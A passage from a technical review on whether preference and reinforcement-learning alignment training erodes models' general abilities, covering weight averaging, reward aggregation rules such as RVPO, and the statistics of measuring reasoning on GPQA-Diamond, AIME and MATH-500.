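$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after preference training. WARM does the same with reward models, whereas this method averages policies. It requires no further training, so designers can test several values of $\alpha$ cheaply. Lin and colleagues found that it gave a better balance between reward and retained ability than nearly all the other methods, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the replay data were four times as large as the preference data. That was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

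They recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, this gives the original weights 80% of the mix and the trained weights only 20%, so anyone using the method should check which model the ratio refers to.

The extended version of the method uses different averaging ratios for the early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained directly on preference pairs, it raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 8.10% to 9.32%, the reading comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. These improvements are small, and the paper acknowledges that the method does not completely eliminate the loss of general ability. Averaging also brings back some of the original weights, so we can't tell from a recovered score whether the skill had been lost or only hidden.

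### Whether the aggregation rule matters

The rule for combining rewards could affect general ability. A rule that keeps rewarding an easy goal, such as correct formatting, may move the policy further from its starting point without making its answers more accurate. But this causal link has not been well tested, because experiments that change the rewards usually measure performance only on the trained task.

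*Trust Your Memory* (2026) trained a smart-home assistant with a product of rewards, so one failure could cancel the whole reward. Replacing the product with a sum lowered accuracy by 4.62%, but only on smart-home tasks. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) removed each of five rewards in turn from a tool-use run and tested the results on three tool-use benchmarks. Every reward helped on at least one benchmark, but the benchmarks couldn't detect a loss in translation or general knowledge.

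*Remember-R1* (2026) tested a wider range of abilities in a vision-language model trained with rewards for correctness, for mentioning relevant visual details and for attention to the image. Removing any one of these rewards lowered several scores, and removing one of them also lowered scores on general and perception tests. Training with all three rewards also produced higher scores on most benchmarks than training with the correctness reward alone. Adding rewards can therefore improve general ability, at least when they encourage a skill that many tasks need. Attention to the image is useful on almost any visual test, so the result may not apply to rewards for format or length.

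Comparing RECAP with equal-weight replay comes closest to isolating the effect of aggregation, since only the weights differ and the tests cover several skills. But changing the weights also changes how much the replay data count, so RECAP may preserve more ability just because it trains differently on the skills being preserved.

A stronger experiment would keep the prompts, rewards and number of steps the same and change only the aggregation rule. It would repeat each run with several random seeds and test skills absent from the training data, using graders that accept correct answers in any format. Comparing checkpoints at the same KL divergence would show whether the rule affects those skills directly or only by changing how far the policy moves.

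## Testing reasoning ability after alignment training

Researchers often give a model a reasoning test after alignment training to check whether the training has damaged it. A drop of a few points can mean the model has lost ability, but it can also come from chance, the choice of checkpoint or how answers are extracted from the model's output.

### What the tests ask

GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark's creators selected them from the 448 questions in GPQA, which experts in those fields wrote. They kept a question only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the skilled people from other fields who tried it did not. On GPQA as a whole, experts scored 65%. Non-experts scored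 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Its 30 problems have whole-number answers, so lucky guesses are rare. MATH-500 problems are easier on average, but their answers can be fractions or formulas, so the grader has to accept different ways of writing the same answer.

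*Likelihood scoring* tests a model on multiple-choice questions without requiring it to write anything. A program calculates the probability the model gives to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer. The alternative is to let the model write a solution and then extract the final answer, which is the usual method for AIME and MATH-500.

Likelihood scoring avoids unreadable answers and solutions cut off by the length limit, but it doesn't test whether the model can complete a long argument. A policy that has learned to repeat a template instead of solving problems might still give the right option the highest probability.

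A small change in a model's probabilities can also change whether its answer is marked correct. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, and the first is correct. If 0.02 moves from the first option to the second, the second becomes the most probable and the score for the question drops from 1 to 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score, which would drop by only 0.02. In his example, where questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, this cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds compared with sampling one answer per question, while always taking the most probable answer doesn't reduce it at all.

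### RVPO on GPQA-Diamond

Montero and colleagues tested RVPO and five other methods on GPQA-Diamond using likelihood scoring, with one training run per setting. They trained the models for this test on 20,000 graduate-level science prompts, separately from the medical models they tested on HealthBench. Each cell gives the best score among six checkpoints, followed by the final score.

| Training reward | 3B | 7B | 14B |
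|---|---|---|---|
| One holistic score from the judge | 0.338, 0.313 | 0.318, 0.283 | 0.394, 0.359 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.343, 0.343 | 0.343, 0.343 | 0.404, 0.338 |
| GDPO | 0.308, 0.293 | 0.323, 0.318 | 0.394, 0.374 |
| Hard minimum | 0.348, 0.283 | 0.323, 0.308 | 0.369, 0.293 |
| Variance penalty | 0.313, 0.308 | 0.318, 0.318 | 0.414, 0.359 |
| RVPO | 0.313, 0.303 | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.384, 0.384 |

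At 14B, RVPO's final checkpoint was also its best, with 76 correct answers. GDPO fell from 78 correct answers at its best checkpoint to 74 at its final one, and the hard minimum fell from 73 to 58.

The first abstract's claim that RVPO avoided late-stage degradation was about this test. Montero and colleagues also concluded in that abstract that the method worked "without sacrificing general capabilities". They make a much weaker claim in the October 2026 version, where they call the comparison a "descriptive parity check". This means that the scores look similar, not that a statistical test has shown them to be equal.

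The weaker claim fits the table better. RVPO's score fell by two questions at 3B, while the weighted sum finished with its best score at both 3B and 7B. With the variance penalty, which the soft minimum approximates, the score fell by 11 questions at 14B.

The table also provides little evidence about the medical runs. For science, Montero and colleagues raised RVPO's $k$ from 1 to 2 during training. With the same schedule, the 7B medical run ended with a HealthBench score of zero, but the 7B science model finished with its best GPQA-Diamond score. The schedule may suit the science prompts better, or likelihood scoring may not detect damage to what the model writes. Having the science models write out solutions to the same 198 questions would help show which explanation is right.

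### What 198 questions can detect

For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 34% accuracy on 198 questions, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, and a single question is worth 0.5. The 95% interval extends about 6.6 points either side of the score. The interval for the difference between two models is wider if their scores are treated as independent. RVPO scored one point higher than GDPO at 14B, but the interval for that difference runs from 8.6 points behind to 10.6 points ahead.

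An interval this wide can't establish parity either. To establish parity, researchers would decide what difference is small enough to ignore, such as 3 points, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the procedure finds no difference when there is none.

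Suppose the aim is to detect a fall in accuracy from 35% to 30%, with an 80% chance of finding it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model answers its own set of questions, the number needed per model is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{0.35\times0.65+0.30\times0.70}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}400.$$

That is seven times as many questions as GPQA-Diamond contains. Comparing the two models' results on each question reduces the number needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this *paired comparison* in general, since it requires nothing extra.

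If 10% of the model's answers go from right to wrong after training and 5% go from wrong to right, the net fall is again 5 points, but only 15% of the verdicts have changed. The variance per question drops from 0.4375 to 0.1475, and about 460 questions are enough to detect the fall. With 198 questions and the same share of changed verdicts, researchers could reliably detect only falls of about 7.6 points or more.

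Under the hard minimum, the score at 14B fell by 7.6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. A paired test would exceed that threshold if at most 57 of the 198 verdicts changed between the two checkpoints. However, that calculation assumes both checkpoints were fixed in advance, and one of them was chosen as the best of six.

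When models write out solutions, random sampling of the answers adds more noise. For a paired comparison with 198 questions, Miller calculates that the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. He slightly understates the benefit of pairing, and his stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8 instead.

AIME is much noisier than MATH-500 because each problem is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds and recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on small tests. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the standard deviation was 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on MATH-500.

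*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) averages 32 answers to each AIME problem. This gives a precise score for those 30 problems but doesn't add new ones. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 5.3 points in the estimate of a model's ability on AIME problems in general.

None of this accounts for differences between training runs. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 4.0 points apart on GPQA-Diamond and at most 2.1 points apart on the other tests. A larger test would compare two trained models more precisely, but with one run per method it couldn't show whether the method caused the difference.

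### The best of six checkpoints

The gap between a run's best and final scores overstates decline, because the best score is partly due to chance. Suppose the policy's ability never changed and six checkpoints were tested, each with an independent, normally distributed error and a standard error of 3.4 points. The best score would exceed the final one by 4.3 points on average, since the highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

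The errors are not independent, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. If two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gap is

$$1.27\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score. With a correlation of 0.7, about 27 of the 198 verdicts would change between two checkpoints, and the expected gap would be 2.3 points. The average fall over the 18 runs in the table is 2.4 points, so the average alone is no evidence of decline if the correlation was about 0.7. Comparing the saved checkpoints question by question would show whether it was.

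Some of the individual declines are probably real. At that correlation, chance alone would lower a score by 13 or more questions in at most about 4% of runs. Scores fell that far in three of the 18 runs, two of which used the hard minimum. The table is therefore better evidence that the hard minimum does harm than that RVPO is better than GDPO.

A run that ends at its best score is also weak evidence of stability. If scores had no trend and no ties, each of the six checkpoints would be equally likely to score highest, so about three of the 18 runs would end at their best by chance. Five did, two with RVPO, two with the weighted sum and one with the variance penalty. Montero and colleagues chose the 7B settings for RVPO and the variance penalty to favour the final checkpoint, without a separate development set, so the steady 7B scores for those two methods may partly reflect that choice.

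The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint before seeing any test results, for example by always using the last one. Researchers who want the best checkpoint can select it using other questions. For GPQA-Diamond, they could use the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset, although these are less reliable and easier on average.

### What the untrained model scored

The GPQA-Diamond table has no row for the Qwen2.5 models before alignment training. It therefore shows which of the six training methods scored highest, but not whether any of them preserved, improved or reduced the models' original ability.

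Yin and colleagues include the untrained model in their results, which changes how to interpret them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 examples or prompts at a time and had the models write out their answers. The AIME column gives the average score across three years of the contest.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 7.7% | 71.6% |
| Supervised, on worked mathematics solutions | 10.1% | 14.8% | 65.8% |
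| Reinforcement learning, mathematics with a correctness check | 43.4% | 14.3% | 79.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, questions from many fields with a correctness check | 38.9% | 12.1% | 77.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, chat with a reward model | 49.0% | 11.7% | 79.2% |

The 38.9% score on GPQA-Diamond is 4.5 points below the untrained model's, though two runs with different seeds differed by nearly as much. Without the untrained model's score in the first row, 38.9% would look like a slightly smaller gain than the others.

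The chat run shows that alignment training need not reduce reasoning ability. Its reward model was not given reference answers, yet the MATH-500 score rose by 7.6 points, or 2.8 standard errors even without pairing the results by question. The rise on GPQA-Diamond is less certain because it equals about 11 questions, and when Yin and colleagues repeated the run with two smaller reward models, the scores were 41.9% and 42.9%, slightly below the untrained model's.

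Published baseline scores cannot always replace a new test of the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models that other groups had made by training DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The developers of one family, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert's group ran every model on the same software and hardware, tuned the sampling settings for each one, and found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model.

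### Unreadable and unfinished answers

The 10.1% score in the table most likely means that many of the model's answers ended without a choice that the grader could read. Lost knowledge alone can't explain the score, because a model that knew no science but always picked an option would get about 50 of the 198 questions right, and this one got 20. The same model's AIME score nearly doubled, so it had not lost the ability to reason.

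Reading a sample of wrong answers can distinguish these failures. Yin and colleagues did this for MATH-500. Before training on mathematics, 26.6% of the model's answers contained reasoning errors, and 1.8% had correct reasoning but gave the final answer in the wrong form. After training, the shares were 19.6% and 0.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from better reasoning, and about one percentage point came from better formatting.

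Test software can change scores by a similar amount. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored S1.1-7B, a model trained on worked solutions, at 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, but DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 26.6% with both. Running one model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Leaving out the chat format that an instruction-trained model expects also lowered its scores.

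A tight output limit favours a policy that has learned to be brief, as in the AMRP comparison. Researchers should report scores under both a tight limit, which may match how people will use the model, and a generous one, which better tests what the model can do.

### Contamination and saturation

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. AIME problems and solutions are easy to find online soon after each contest. Contamination can raise a model's score both before and after alignment training. It can also hide a loss of reasoning ability, because a model that has memorized an answer may still give it after becoming worse at solving the problem.

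Results on newer problems give some indirect evidence. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2024, the two scored 10.0 and 7.3 points higher than the original model. On AIME 2025, one scored 0.9 points lower than the original and the other 0.1 points higher. DeepScaleR, trained from DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, improved by about 8 points on both tests.

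Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the gains that failed to carry over as overfitting. Contamination is one possible cause, but developers may also have chosen their training settings by looking at AIME 2024 scores. The 2025 problems were also harder for these models. A test written after the model's training data were collected avoids contamination, and using it only once prevents developers from tuning settings to it.

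A test can also become too easy. Leading models now score above 90% on GPQA-Diamond, leaving fewer than 20 questions on which they could improve. The test could still reveal a severe loss in such a model, but a moderate one might not affect the questions it answers reliably.

Small models have the opposite problem, because a model that starts close to chance has little measurable ability to lose. After training, the 3B models in the RVPO comparison got between 56 and 68 answers correct, while guessing would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 6. For models of this size, MATH-500 would usually be a better test, as long as they solve a fair share of its problems before training.

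### An experiment that isolates aggregation

Yin and colleagues changed only the reward between two of their runs, which used the same 5,000 mathematics prompts in the same order with the same optimiser. A similar experiment could test the aggregation rule alone by also holding the rewards fixed and comparing a plain sum, the average of normalised channels and the soft minimum.

Some rules produce smaller advantages than others, which can shrink the updates as a lower learning rate would. Standardising the final advantages over each batch in every run would remove most of that difference. Each rule should also get the same number of pilot runs for tuning, on prompts that the final tests don't use.

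Control runs that each train on a single reward would show whether a loss in reasoning ability comes from combining the rewards. With rewards for correctness and length, for example, one set of runs would train on correctness alone and another on length alone. If the length-only policy loses as much reasoning ability as the policies trained on both, the length reward is a more likely cause than the rule for combining the two rewards.

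Researchers should compare the policies at the same training step and at the same KL divergence from the starting model, measured on a common set of prompts. If the policies differ at the same step but not at the same divergence, stopping one run earlier might work as well as changing its rule.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. The 4.0-point gap between the two seeds on GPQA-Diamond suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.8 points, but this estimate rests on a single pair. If it is right, detecting a 5-point difference between two rules would take six or seven runs of each, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 15. This many runs is feasible for small models. Montero and colleagues needed about 4.5 hours for a 7B rubric run on a machine with eight H100 processors. At that speed, seven seeds for each of three rules and two single-reward controls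 would take just under a week.

The main result should be the score at a training step fixed in advance. If researchers also pick a best checkpoint, they should use separate questions to pick it. They should run every test on the model from before alignment training under the same settings, compare the two models question by question, and use enough questions to detect the smallest loss that would matter.

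GPQA-Diamond is a science test, so it is a poor measure of general capability after training on graduate-level science. Tests of translation, reading comprehension, coding and mathematics with written solutions would be better for those runs. Researchers should report each test separately because an average can rise while one skill collapses, as happened in the AMRP comparison, where gains in format and length masked the loss of accuracy.
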